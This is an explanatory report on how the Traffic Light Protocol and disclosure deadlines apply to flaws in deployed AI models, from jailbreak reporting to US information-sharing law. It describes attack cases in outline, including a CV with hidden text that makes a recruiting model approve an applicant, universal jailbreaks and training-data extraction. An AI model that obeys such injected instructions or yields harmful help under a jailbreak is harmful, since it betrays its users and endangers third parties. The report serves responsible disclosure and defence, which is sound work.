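# The Traffic Light Protocol and disclosure timelines for vulnerabilities in deployed AI models

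## What is a vulnerability in a deployed AI model, and who needs to know about it?

A vulnerability in a deployed AI model is a weakness that lets someone make the model, or a product built on it, do something its provider meant to prevent. The provider is the company that runs or releases the model and could fix it. An outsider who finds a vulnerability has to decide whom to tell and when to make it public, while people are already using the model. Security researchers have a convention for each decision. The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) is a set of labels that the source of information uses to state how far recipients may share it. A disclosure window is the time between the first report to the provider and publication, usually counted in days. Both conventions come from computer security, where a weakness is usually a mistake that a programmer can correct, but many weaknesses in AI models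 are not of this kind.

### The model and the layers around it

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is built around a trained model, a very large set of numbers that the provider's computers adjust, using text and other data, until the model gives useful answers. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, weaknesses in such models are often hard to identify precisely, even when they are easy to exploit, because nobody writes these numbers by hand.

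The provider puts safeguards around the trained model. The most important for this report are safety classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they classify as dangerous. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, uses them alongside access controls, safety training of the model itself and later monitoring of how people use it. The product is the website, app or programming interface through which people reach the model. Many products also let the model operate tools such as a mailbox, a calendar or a database.

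One trained model can be part of several deployed systems. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, both from mid-2026, run on the same underlying model (Infosecurity Magazine, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). A weakness in that model would be present in both, but a gap in the classifiers around one need not affect the other. In *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of twelve systems for reporting AI flaws, developers said that to fix a problem they need to know the model, its version, the user's location and how the user reached the model. Most of the reporting forms ask in a standard way only for the model's name.

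### Four things that can go wrong

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that bypasses its safeguards and gets it to give help its provider meant it to refuse. The user wants the forbidden answer, and any victims are other people. Some jailbreaks produce only mildly undesirable behaviour. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the UK's AI Security Institute contrasts getting a single toxic remark with having a reusable method that keeps producing accurate, harmful information over the many exchanges a dangerous project requires.

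Some leading models have many universal jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that research by one of them found tens to hundreds in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques. When Anthropic returned Fable 5 to service in summer 2026, its testers had found none in that model. Anthropic still expected that someone eventually would, and suspected that no provider could yet make a model that resists every jailbreak.

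In a prompt injection, the user is the victim. Somebody hides instructions in material that the model will read, and the model follows them against the user's wishes. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One candidate has hidden text in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model does so. David C attributes this to how language models work. A database can keep commands separate from the data it stores, but a language model receives a single sequence of text and predicts what comes next, with no built-in boundary between the recruiter's request and the candidate's CV.

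Training-data extraction means getting a model to reproduce text it was trained on. This can harm people whose private details or copyrighted work appear in that text, and they may never have used the model. In 2023, researchers, including some at Google, showed that ChatGPT could be made to do this. In December of that year, The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft, offering as evidence articles that ChatGPT had reproduced word for word.

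### Flaws in the model and flaws in the product

The ChatGPT extraction is an example of a model-level flaw, a weakness in what a model has learned to do or in the safeguards around it. Correcting a line of code can't remove such a flaw, so the provider has to retrain the model or add filters, and neither is as clean a fix as a software patch.

A product-level flaw lies in the software, permissions or connections built around a model. LangChain, a widely used library for linking language models to other programs, had one in 2023. An attacker could write text that led the model to produce harmful code, which the library then ran on the host computer. The fix changed the library so that it no longer ran such code, and did not require changing the model.

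Prompt injection is both a model problem and a product problem, because its cause is in the model but the amount of damage depends on the product. David C measures the possible harm by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the connected tools. The same hidden instruction might spoil a summary in a chatbot that has no tools, but empty a mailbox in an assistant that can send and delete email.

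Much of what people wrote in 2026 about AI and vulnerabilities concerns the ability of AI models to find bugs in other people's software, rather than flaws in the models themselves. Melissa Hathaway's call for urgent action, whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026), is about this ability. So is the work of Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the White House launched in July 2026. Steptoe, a law firm, describes Gold Eagle's task as coordinating the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches. The two subjects overlap when someone jailbreaks a model to find bugs. Anthropic tries to stop Fable 5 from finding software bugs that other widely available models cannot find, and a jailbreak could release that ability. The jailbreak would be a flaw in the model, even though the bugs found with it would be in other software.

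### From "vulnerability" to "flaw"

Security people define "vulnerability" in different ways, and whether a jailbreak counts as one depends on the definition. The narrowest definition in common use comes from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, a public catalogue that the American non-profit MITRE manages. It requires a weakness in software, firmware, hardware or a service component that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. This means an attacker can read what should be secret, alter what should stay intact, or stop something from working.

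The LangChain flaw clearly fits this definition and received a CVE number. A jailbreak that produces instructions for a weapon fits less well, because it need not expose another user's data, change any file or interrupt the service. One could stretch "integrity" to cover a model that breaks its provider's rules, but the definition would still exclude a model that rates equally qualified job applicants differently by race if no attacker is involved.

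*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) adds two difficulties that would remain even if the words were read more loosely. The first is that everybody expects a model to make mistakes. One junk email that gets past a spam filter isn't worth reporting, and even thousands may only call for fresh training data, but a simple, repeatable way around the filter is worth reporting. For some models a single bad output is intolerable, so someone has to judge case by case where the threshold lies. The second difficulty is that reports are hard to check. Most commercial models run on the provider's own computers, users can't see which version they are getting, and nobody outside can reproduce the problem after a repair. Existing institutions have handled such flaws unevenly. When the firm Skylight Cyber found a way past Cylance's machine-learning malware detector, the CERT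 Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University issued a formal notice, but the finding never got a CVE number.

Cattell and colleagues therefore proposed a broader term, "flaw", which they define as "any unexpected model behavior" outside "the defined intent and scope" of the model's design. The provider sets out that intent and scope in a published document called a model card, so the same behaviour can be a flaw in one model and not in another. Hate speech is a flaw in a system whose provider promises in the model card to block it, but it may not be one in a raw model offered without protections. Anthropic likewise does not count it as a security problem when users get Claude to reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation, because the company publishes those instructions.

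A provider that writes the card could word it so that its model's flaws don't count as flaws. To prevent this, Cattell and colleagues propose an independent panel to which people who report flaws could appeal, and a rule that brings any widespread use of a model into scope even if the provider never planned for it. Longpre and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving the designer's intent out of their definition. They define a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows a breach of a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of using the system. They use "incident" only for an event that has already caused harm, loss or a policy violation, so a flaw may exist for months before there is an incident.

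Their wording closely follows an older definition in CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), which counts anything that allows someone to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy" as a vulnerability. That would include many jailbreaks. Official usage has not settled on this broad definition, however. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), from CISA and other cybersecurity agencies, still defines a vulnerability as an exploitable weakness in software, hardware or configuration. "Flaw" is the safer word for AI models because it does not depend on which definition is used.

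### Telling the provider first

Coordinated disclosure means telling the provider privately and publishing later, at an agreed or announced time. CERT/CC, which has handled reports of software vulnerabilities since 1988, describes it as a process in which everyone who knows of the problem keeps asking what to do about it and who else needs to know. The process ends when no further action is needed and everyone who needs to know has been told.

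Many people still call this responsible disclosure. Microsoft's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010), by Katie Moussouris, explains why the company dropped that name. Most software makers used "responsible" to mean that a finder told only the maker until a patch was out. Supporters of full disclosure instead published every detail immediately to force a faster patch. Each side considered its own approach responsible. CERT/CC makes the same complaint about the term, noting that companies call it irresponsible to publish before there is a patch, while finders say the same of companies that take too long to produce one. Microsoft also changed its policy slightly, so that finders could report through a trusted third party, and finder and maker could publish details before a patch existed if attacks had already begun.

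While the provider works on a repair, those who know of the flaw may agree to an embargo. CERT/CC's *Embargo Principles* define this as an informal agreement not to publish until a later date, and require a definite end date, normally a few days to a few months away. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA), by contrast, is a contract and can carry penalties. Participants may leave an embargo at any time, and when it ends they may publish but don't have to. A reporter can also announce a disclosure window and keep to it whether or not the provider agrees, as the researchers who extracted ChatGPT's training data did when they told OpenAI privately and published after 90 days.

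Keeping a flaw secret carries the risk of rediscovery, meaning that someone else may find it in the meantime. For this reason, CISA and its partner agencies warn that a long embargo does not necessarily reduce danger.

### Who could use the knowledge

The reporter, who is usually also the finder, makes the first decision, which is whether to stay silent, tell the provider, publish the flaw, or sell it to someone who will use it. Longpre and Appel observe in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that many researchers report nothing, or tell only one developer when other developers' systems have the same weakness.

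The provider has the strongest claim to an early report because it can change the model, tighten the classifiers or withdraw a feature. Other providers may need the report almost as much. Flaws often transfer between similar models, so a technique that defeats one company's safeguards is worth testing against the others. (Longpre and colleagues call a flaw that affects many systems "universal". This is different from a universal jailbreak, which can work for every kind of harmful request on one model and fail on all others.) Recipients do not pass reports on by default, so the finder has to tell each affected company.

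Companies that build products on a model cannot retrain it, but they can limit the harm a flaw does to their customers. A firm that learns of a new prompt injection could stop its email assistant from sending messages or opening files while it handles mail from strangers. These firms are hard to find because many do not disclose which model their products use.

A coordinator is a third party that passes a report to all the affected companies and manages the publication date. CERT/CC does this for software, but has found that the approach has limits in machine learning. It published a notice about a weakness shared by every classifier trained with gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's parameters. There was no single maker to notify and no list of products that used gradient descent.

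Governments can warn the operators of important systems, and they can also act against the model itself. On 12 June 2026 the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that barred foreign nationals from using them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone until 1 July. Barton-Cooper and Gleave link the shutdown of Fable 5 to an alleged jailbreak of narrow scope.

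Publishing a vulnerability lets the public decide how far to trust the model, which uses to avoid and whether the provider is doing its job, but it also informs attackers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a report that Boko Haram, the Nigerian armed group, trains members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons and attack plans. CERT/CC advises limiting an embargo to the fewest people who can deal with the problem, since each additional person makes a leak more likely. If the flaw transfers between models, even that minimum group includes the provider's competitors.

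## How does the Traffic Light Protocol decide who may receive a report?

A reporter who sends a jailbreak to a provider under the Traffic Light Protocol puts a label such as TLP:AMBER above the text, and the recipients share the report only as widely as the label allows. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, a standard now in version 2.0, sets out the rules. FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, is an international association of teams that handle attacks and vulnerabilities for companies, governments and other organizations.

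In the standard, the supplier is the "source" and everyone else is a "recipient". A recipient who wants to share more widely than the label allows must first get explicit permission from the source. The source can add restrictions beyond the label, and recipients must follow those too. The source must make sure that recipients understand the labels and can follow them. Incident response teams use TLP routinely, but a reporter can't assume that whoever reads a provider's general support inbox has heard of it, so a sentence explaining the label is worth adding.

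### What each label allows

FIRST counts four labels and treats AMBER+STRICT as a narrower form of AMBER.

| Label | Who may receive the information | When a source may use it |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals to whom the source gave it; at a meeting, only those present | Nobody can act on it effectively without significant risk to the privacy, reputation or operations of the organisations involved |
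| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | As for AMBER, when the source wants to keep the information inside the organisation |
| TLP:AMBER | People in the recipient's organisation, and among its clients, who need to know | Recipients need support to act on it, but sharing it outside the organisations involved carries risk |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's community, but not through publicly accessible channels | It would raise awareness in the wider community |
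| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone, subject to copyright | It carries minimal or no foreseeable risk of misuse |

RED applies to individuals, not to the companies they work for. An engineer who receives a jailbreak under RED may not show it to the colleague who maintains the safety classifier. This makes RED better suited to a first conversation than to a report that a whole team has to act on.

FIRST defines an "organization" as a group whose members share a formal affiliation and follow common policies set by the organization. A single company qualifies. An organization can also be as broad as all the members of an information-sharing body, though rarely broader. If a reporter sends a jailbreak to an industry body under AMBER+STRICT, staff at every member company might therefore be able to read it. A reporter who wants a smaller audience should name the companies that may receive the report.

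A "community" is a looser group whose members share goals, practices and informal trust. It can be as large as all the cybersecurity practitioners in a country. If the source doesn't define the community, recipients should assume that it means the cybersecurity or defence community. That default is a poor fit for flaws in the model itself. It would let a bank's network engineer read about a jailbreak, but might exclude an academic who studies how language models behave and could test the same prompts on other models.

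### Do a provider's customers count as clients?

AMBER lets a recipient warn its clients, which FIRST defines as people or entities "that receive cybersecurity services from an organization". On the plain wording, this doesn't include someone who pays a provider for a chatbot, or a shop that rents a model to answer its customers' emails, because the service they receive is a language model and not cybersecurity.

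However, FIRST includes clients so that they can protect themselves, which supports sharing reports with companies that build on a model. These companies can limit the harm from a new prompt injection only if somebody tells them about it. The provider might argue that its safety classifiers are a security service that comes with the model. This argument is more convincing for a prompt injection, which threatens the customer's own data, than for a jailbreak, where the customer may be the person the classifier is meant to stop.

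If a provider also sells a service that scans code for vulnerabilities, the buyers of that service count as its clients. For teams with national responsibility, the standard also counts stakeholders and constituents as clients. A national cybersecurity agency that received an AMBER report could therefore warn the hospitals and power companies it looks after, while a provider that received the same report would need permission to warn business customers that aren't clients. A reporter can give that permission in advance by writing under the label that the provider may also tell companies that build products on the model.

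### Marking a report

In an email or chat message, the label and any extra restrictions must come directly before the information they apply to. The label should also be in the subject line of an email. Where needed, the writer marks where the labelled text ends, so a reporter can put a harmless summary and working prompts in one message under different labels. In a document, the label must be in the header and footer of every page, in at least 12-point type if possible.

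Labels contain no spaces and stay in their original form in every language, so a TLP:RED report written in Spanish keeps that label. FIRST lets the designers of automated systems decide how those systems use the labels. If a provider's web form has no field for a label, the reporter can type it at the top of the description.

### From four colours to version 2.0

According to Help Net Security's *FIRST launches Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 with important updates*, the National Infrastructure Security Co-ordination Centre, a British government body, established the protocol in 1999 to encourage security professionals in government and business to share information. As other countries adopted it, FIRST began working to unify the definitions in 2015, and its working group drafted a common set in June 2016.

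Version 1.0 had four colours, with WHITE for information that anyone could share. FIRST published version 2.0 after its June 2022 conference. The new version renamed WHITE as CLEAR and added AMBER+STRICT, which lets a source exclude the recipient's clients without writing out the restriction. It replaced version 1.0 on 1 January 2023.

Older and local versions remain in use, however. *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) Designations*, from FS-ISAC, through which financial firms share information about threats, still includes WHITE. Its AMBER label allows a member to share a report with staff who need to know and with service providers bound by contract to keep it confidential, but does not include the member's clients. A bank could therefore share the same AMBER report with its suppliers under FS-ISAC's rules and with its clients under FIRST's. A reporter who means FIRST's version should write "TLP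 2.0".

### One jailbreak, from RED to CLEAR

Suppose that Mina, a researcher, finds a universal jailbreak in a model made by a fictional company, Alder. She doesn't yet know who at Alder handles such reports, so she arranges a video call with two members of its security team and tells them that the call is TLP:RED, which means that only the three people on the call may know what she shows them. The two employees confirm that the jailbreak works and want to bring in the engineers who maintain the classifiers. They need Mina's permission because she is the source, and their own manager can't give it for her.

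Mina agrees and sends a written report labelled TLP:AMBER+STRICT. Anyone at Alder who needs the report for their work may read it, including the engineers and the staff who search old conversations for signs that somebody has already used the jailbreak. The sales department may not, because it doesn't need the report. Alder needs Mina's consent to pass the report to an outside testing firm, a business customer or another provider.

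Alder then asks to warn a company that runs a tutoring app on its model. Mina writes a short description without the prompts and labels it TLP:AMBER. Because the tutoring company might not count as a client, she adds that Alder may share it with companies that build on the model. The full report stays at TLP:AMBER+STRICT.

Next, Mina tries her prompts on Birch's model, and they work there too. She can tell Birch without asking Alder, because a TLP label restricts only the recipients of information, and she is the source. She sends Birch the full report under AMBER+STRICT. Staff at Alder and Birch still may not discuss it with each other until Mina gives permission.

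Mina can't tell Birch how Alder's new classifier recognises the jailbreak unless Alder gives permission, however useful the information would be to Birch. Alder shared it with her under AMBER+STRICT during the repair, so Alder is the source and Mina is a recipient. If Birch's staff had discovered the jailbreak on their own, no label would have limited what they did with their discovery.

Once both companies have strengthened their safeguards, Mina wants other developers to test their models. She relabels her report TLP:GREEN and defines the community as safety and security staff at AI providers and at government institutes that test models. These people may forward the report among themselves but may not post it on a public website. Mina can relabel her own findings without anyone's permission, but Alder's account of its classifier keeps its old label until Alder changes it.

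The last step is TLP:CLEAR, which lets anyone read the report and pass it on. Mina again decides for her own work, and each company for what it told her. But FIRST intends CLEAR for information with little or no foreseeable risk of misuse, and prompts that still work on another company's model would not fit that description. Mina could publish an account of the method under CLEAR and leave the prompts at GREEN. She should be sure before she does so, because people will still know what they read even if she later restricts the report.

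### What the labels do not cover

Nothing in the example required Mina to move from one label to the next. TLP labels have no dates, and a report marked AMBER+STRICT keeps that label until its source changes it. A reporter can give permission in advance by writing "TLP:AMBER+STRICT until 1 March, then TLP:CLEAR", but the date is the reporter's own addition. A label also doesn't stop its source from publishing, so Mina could have published the jailbreak the day after her RED call without breaking any TLP rule. If Alder wanted her to promise not to, it would have had to ask for an embargo or a contract.

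TLP also does little to restrict how recipients use information. FIRST did not design it to handle licensing terms or rules for encrypting and handling information. Alder may train a classifier on Mina's prompts without asking her, because training is a use and the prompts never leave the company. Most reporters would want this, but TLP would also let Alder build a commercial product from her work. If Alder gave its training examples to Birch, though, it would be sharing her prompts, and the label would apply.

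Pasting a report into an AI tool could be either use or sharing. The standard does not mention AI tools, and FIRST appears to have issued no guidance on them, although its working group is preparing detailed examples of how to apply the labels. The sensible test is who could see the text afterwards. If an Alder engineer pastes the report into an assistant that Birch runs, the text goes to Birch's computers, which almost certainly counts as sharing it outside the organisation. If Alder runs the assistant itself, the text stays inside the company and AMBER+STRICT may allow it, provided that only people with a need to know can read the logs. RED does not allow this, because not even one colleague may have access to the text through the logs.

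Training a model on a report is also risky because the model can later reproduce the text, as ChatGPT did with some of its training data in 2023. To prevent this, a reporter can forbid recipients from putting the report into any AI tool. But the standard obliges recipients to follow additional "sharing restrictions", and a recipient could argue that using a tool on its own computers isn't sharing. A reporter who wants firm control over how recipients use the report therefore needs an agreement that covers use as well as sharing.

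TLP is a convention, and FIRST says it is not a formal classification scheme. The standard sets no penalty for ignoring a label, so a recipient who does so mainly risks losing the source's trust and future reports. Some sharing bodies adopt the labels as rules for their members, as FS-ISAC has done in its operating rules. FIRST also does not intend the labels to affect freedom-of-information laws, so an AMBER label alone would not stop a journalist from obtaining a report sent to a government agency.

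### Contracts instead of labels

Unlike a TLP label, an NDA is enforceable in court, can limit what people do with information as well as whom they tell, and can run for a fixed period. But it binds only those who sign it, whereas a label stays with the text and every later recipient can see it.

A TLP label and an NDA also give different people control over sharing. When Mina labels her report, Alder has to ask her, as the source, before sharing it more widely than the label allows. If Alder had made her sign an NDA before accepting the report, as some bug bounties do, she would have to ask Alder before speaking about her own discovery. Labelling the report TLP:CLEAR afterwards would not release her from the contract.

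In Project Glasswing, a contract set the sharing rules and Anthropic later loosened them. Anthropic announced the project in April 2026 to let selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model, for defensive cybersecurity. The partners were looking for vulnerabilities in ordinary software, not in the model, but they faced the same question about whom they could tell. Babu (2026), in *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*, quotes Anthropic as saying that there was never a specific Glasswing NDA. Partners had asked for confidentiality before they shared sensitive findings, partly because they feared that attackers would target them, and the agreements they signed included it. According to Quartz (2026), the original policy required partners to keep their findings inside the programme.

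In May 2026 Anthropic began telling partners that they could generally disclose their involvement and share findings, tools, best practices and code at their own discretion. Recipients could include security teams at other companies, industry bodies, regulators, government agencies, open-source maintainers, journalists or the public. Partners still have to follow responsible-disclosure norms, which means allowing enough time for patches and withholding details that attackers could use. Anthropic said it had adapted the rules as the programme matured, but it was also under political pressure. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wrote to its chief executive that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent cyber risks.

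In TLP terms, the original rule was close to AMBER+STRICT with the whole programme as the organisation, and the new one lets each partner choose its own label. Under TLP, a partner that found a flaw would have been the source and could have chosen the label from the start, whereas under the contract it had to wait for Anthropic to change its policy. But the partners had asked for a binding assurance, which TLP could not have given them. Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organisations to the original group of roughly 50, so even a rule confining findings to the programme could now let some 200 organisations see them.

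### The American playbook and the law behind it

In January 2025, the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), a partnership with industry run by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*. The playbook explains how companies can voluntarily share information about AI-related incidents and vulnerabilities, and uses TLP as its main marking system. It also provides for sharing without attribution, so that others can learn of a flaw without learning who reported it. TLP labels alone do not ensure this, because they limit who may see information but not whether recipients may name its source.

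The playbook covers cybersecurity and excludes AI safety topics. A prompt injection that steals a company's email is clearly within its scope. A jailbreak that produces instructions for making a biological weapon looks much more like a safety problem, even if the method and prompts are nearly the same. The playbook is therefore least useful to people who report the most concerning jailbreaks.

The legal protections for sharing threat information rest on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which is often abbreviated to CISA but is separate from the agency of that name. The Act's main permission, *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* in the U.S. Code, lets a company share a "cyber threat indicator" or a defensive measure with the federal government or any other company for a cybersecurity purpose. Companies that exchange this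 information for that purpose do not break antitrust law, which could protect a provider that warns its competitors about a flaw their models share. Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove personal information not directly connected with the threat, so a provider sharing logs of an attack would first have to take out unrelated details about its users.

The U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* shields private companies from lawsuits over sharing that follows the Act's rules. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) says the shared information is also exempt from federal and state disclosure requirements. This protects it from freedom-of-information requests, which TLP does not do.

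The Act may also give a label legal force. A company that receives an indicator must comply with lawful restrictions the sender has placed on its "sharing or use". The provision does not mention TLP, but a label is an obvious way to state a restriction on sharing. Because the provision also covers use, a sender who wrote "do not put this into an AI tool" would have a stronger case under the Act than under TLP alone.

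All this depends on whether a jailbreak counts as a cyber threat indicator, and under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) it may not. An indicator can describe "a method of defeating a security control", but a security control has to protect confidentiality, integrity or availability, as in the CVE definition, and a classifier that blocks instructions for a weapon may not do so. The definition of a cybersecurity threat also excludes anything that solely involves breaking consumer terms of service, which may be all that someone does by jailbreaking a chatbot from an ordinary account.

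Jailbreaks that release help with hacking are more likely to meet the Act's definition of a threat. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that obtained cyberattack assistance from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Act defines a threat as an action "on or through an information system" that may lead to an unauthorised attempt to harm an information system. It does not require the two systems to be the same, so using a jailbroken model to attack somebody else's network could qualify. A jailbreak for biological weapons would be much harder to fit under this definition. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Act does not specifically address AI, and that some observers want Congress to widen its definitions.

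The Act was still in force in early December 2026 but was due to expire on 11 December. Its original ten-year term ended in autumn 2025, and Congress has since extended it for short periods. It lapsed from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and came up for renewal again on 30 January 2026, according to McDonald Hopkins' *The uncertain future of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*. Congress renewed it on 3 February, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* (2026), and later extended it to 11 December.

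The Trump administration supports a longer renewal, as do 35 business groups that asked Congress for a ten-year extension. Starks (2026) reports in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, will agree only if Congress also restricts practices at CISA that he regards as threats to free speech. A spending bill introduced in the House on 8 December would extend the Act again (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve under House*). If the Act lapsed, people could still use TLP, but companies would lose the antitrust and liability protections that make it safer to send a labelled report to a rival.

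### Does anyone use TLP for jailbreaks?

No AI company, evaluator or information-sharing body appears to have publicly used TLP for jailbreaks, although companies may do so in private. The closest arrangement is at the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers. Its member firms signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models, and the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists jailbreaks among the vulnerabilities covered. Its *Progress Update* reports that members have since exchanged collections of jailbreaks, using legal and technical arrangements that keep the exchange confidential and within antitrust law.

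These firms have signed an agreement with one another, so they do not need a public convention. An independent researcher has not signed it and so has more use for a label. If the researcher wanted every member of the Forum to see a jailbreak, TLP:AMBER+STRICT could work with a note saying that "organisation" means all the member firms. Without the note, a company that received the report could reasonably conclude that it had to keep the jailbreak to itself.

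## Where did the 90-day deadline come from, and why is it getting shorter?

A TLP label doesn't include a date, so a reporter who wants one has to take it from another convention. The usual choice has been the 90-day deadline made popular by Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, whoever makes it. In November 2026, Project Zero announced that it would shorten the deadline in steps, and three days later Anthropic announced a faster cut. Both changes concern bugs in ordinary software, but people who report flaws in AI models have borrowed their deadlines from software security, including the researchers who extracted ChatGPT's training data.

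### A compromise between secrecy and exposure

Before deadlines, a finder who told only the vendor (the company or open-source project responsible for the software) had no way to speed up a patch, but full disclosure gave attackers the details before anyone could install one.

A deadline gives the vendor time to write a patch before the vulnerability becomes public. It also gives the reporter leverage, because the vendor knows the publication date is fixed and can't delay it by failing to answer. This leverage lasts only as long as vendors believe the reporter will publish without a patch.

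CERT/CC (2000) announced an early version of the deadline on Bugtraq, a mailing list for security researchers. From 9 October 2000, it would publish vulnerabilities 45 days after the first report, with or without a patch. It would still withhold working attack code, Government Technology reported at the time. CERT/CC still has the 45-day deadline in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, where it also explains why it doesn't publish sooner or wait for a patch. It tells those who want faster publication that large organisations already find 45 days tough, and that a shorter period wouldn't realistically help. It tells those who prefer silence until a patch exists that researchers who see no responsible disclosure often feel they must publish on their own to force the vendor to act.

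Others kept waiting for vendors until 2010. That year Google set a 60-day deadline for bugs it found, and the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), which buys bugs from independent researchers and reports them to vendors, followed with a six-month deadline, according to Dark Reading's *Researchers Throw Down Vulnerability-Disclosure Gauntlet*. ZDI had about 120 reports that vendors had not fixed, some three years old, according to CRN's *HP's Zero Day Initiative Gives Vendors Patching Deadline*. It later cut its deadline to 120 days. Gorenc (2022), in *New Disclosure Timelines for Bugs Resulting from Incomplete Patches*, says the shorter deadline helped vendors fix bugs sooner, but gives no figures.

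Google's researchers had also let vendors set the timing for more than a decade. According to Project Zero (2019, last updated July 2025), many fixes took over six months and some never came. The team then chose a 90-day deadline, which it wanted to be "ambitious, fair, and realistically achievable", but it gives no formula for that number. By July 2025 it had made 2,131 reports under the deadline and published 95 of them without a patch, so by its count vendors had met the deadline 95.5% of the time. One vendor responded 40% faster than before, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates.

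Those are Project Zero's own figures, and vendors may have sped up for other reasons too. The team also acknowledges that some vendors put its reports ahead of reports that had no deadline, so part of the gain may have come from slower fixes for bugs that other people reported.

Google enforced the deadline on 11 January 2015 by publishing flaws in Microsoft's software two days before Microsoft had planned to patch them, and a senior Microsoft security director publicly criticised Google (eWeek, *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions*). A month later Google added a 14-day grace period for vendors that had already scheduled a patch, according to MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015).

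### The main clocks today

| Finder or coordinator | Standard window | What starts it | What extends it | What cuts it short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | The initial report | A fix that requires changes to a standard or to core parts of an operating system; negotiation with the vendor | Active exploitation or an especially serious threat |
| Project Zero | 90 days; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 | The report to the vendor | Rare exceptions only | Active exploitation; publication by someone else; a request from the vendor |
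| Zero Day Initiative | 120 days | A reply from the vendor | ZDI's discretion, in rare circumstances | No reply from the vendor; a bug that results from a faulty patch |

CERT/CC tells vendors that its 45-day deadline runs from its first attempt to contact them, so a vendor that ignores early messages has less time left to respond.

The Zero Day Initiative's *Disclosure Policy* gives vendors the longest window, 120 days, but only if they respond. If a vendor doesn't reply within five business days, ZDI staff try again. They may turn to an intermediary after five more, and may publish an advisory 15 business days after the first contact. If 120 days pass without a patch or a reasonable explanation, ZDI publishes a limited advisory with ways to reduce the risk. A vendor whose earlier patch was faulty gets 30, 60 or 90 days, depending on how severe the bug is, how much the earlier patch protects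 users and whether attacks are likely. Customers of TrendAI, the security company behind ZDI, may receive protective filters on the day the vendor gets the report.

From 2021 until 13 November 2026, Project Zero followed a rule it called 90+30. A vendor had 90 days to release a patch. If it did, the team waited 30 days after the patch before publishing details, to give users time to install it. In one example from Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, a patch on day 47 led to publication on day 77. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) replaced this rule with "Full X", which removes the extra 30 days and the grace period. The team now publishes X days after the report, whatever the vendor has done by then, and X is currently 90.

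Some windows became longer and others shorter. Details of the bug patched on day 47 would now come out on day 90, 13 days later than before, while details of the bug patched on day 83 would come out 23 days earlier. The sooner a vendor releases a patch, the more time users have to install it before the details come out. Once X falls to 30, a vendor that wants to give users three weeks to install a patch will have to release it within nine days.

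If attackers are already using a bug, Project Zero follows Google's general seven-day deadline. Google accepts that some vendors can't produce a patch that fast, but considers a week long enough for them to tell users how to protect themselves, for instance by temporarily switching off a service.

Since July 2025, initially as a trial, Project Zero has also publicly announced that a report exists within about a week of reporting a bug. The notice names the vendor and product and gives the report date and deadline, but leaves out technical details and attack code. Willis (2025) explained that companies that build products from other vendors' components often take a long time to adopt an existing fix, and that an early notice would alert them to look out for one. In TLP terms, the notice is CLEAR while the report stays restricted.

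### Anthropic's cut to 30 days

Anthropic's change, announced on 16 November 2026, covers bugs that its Claude models find in other people's software. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, sets the old and new numbers side by side:

| Event | Reports made before 1 January 2027 | Reports made from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Publication of a high- or critical-severity bug | 90 days | 30 days |
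| Publication of any other bug | 90 days | 45 days |
| Escalation to an outside coordinator if nobody replies | 30 days | 15 days |
| Full technical details after a patch | 45 days | 30 days |
| Publication of a bug under active exploitation | 7 days | 7 days |

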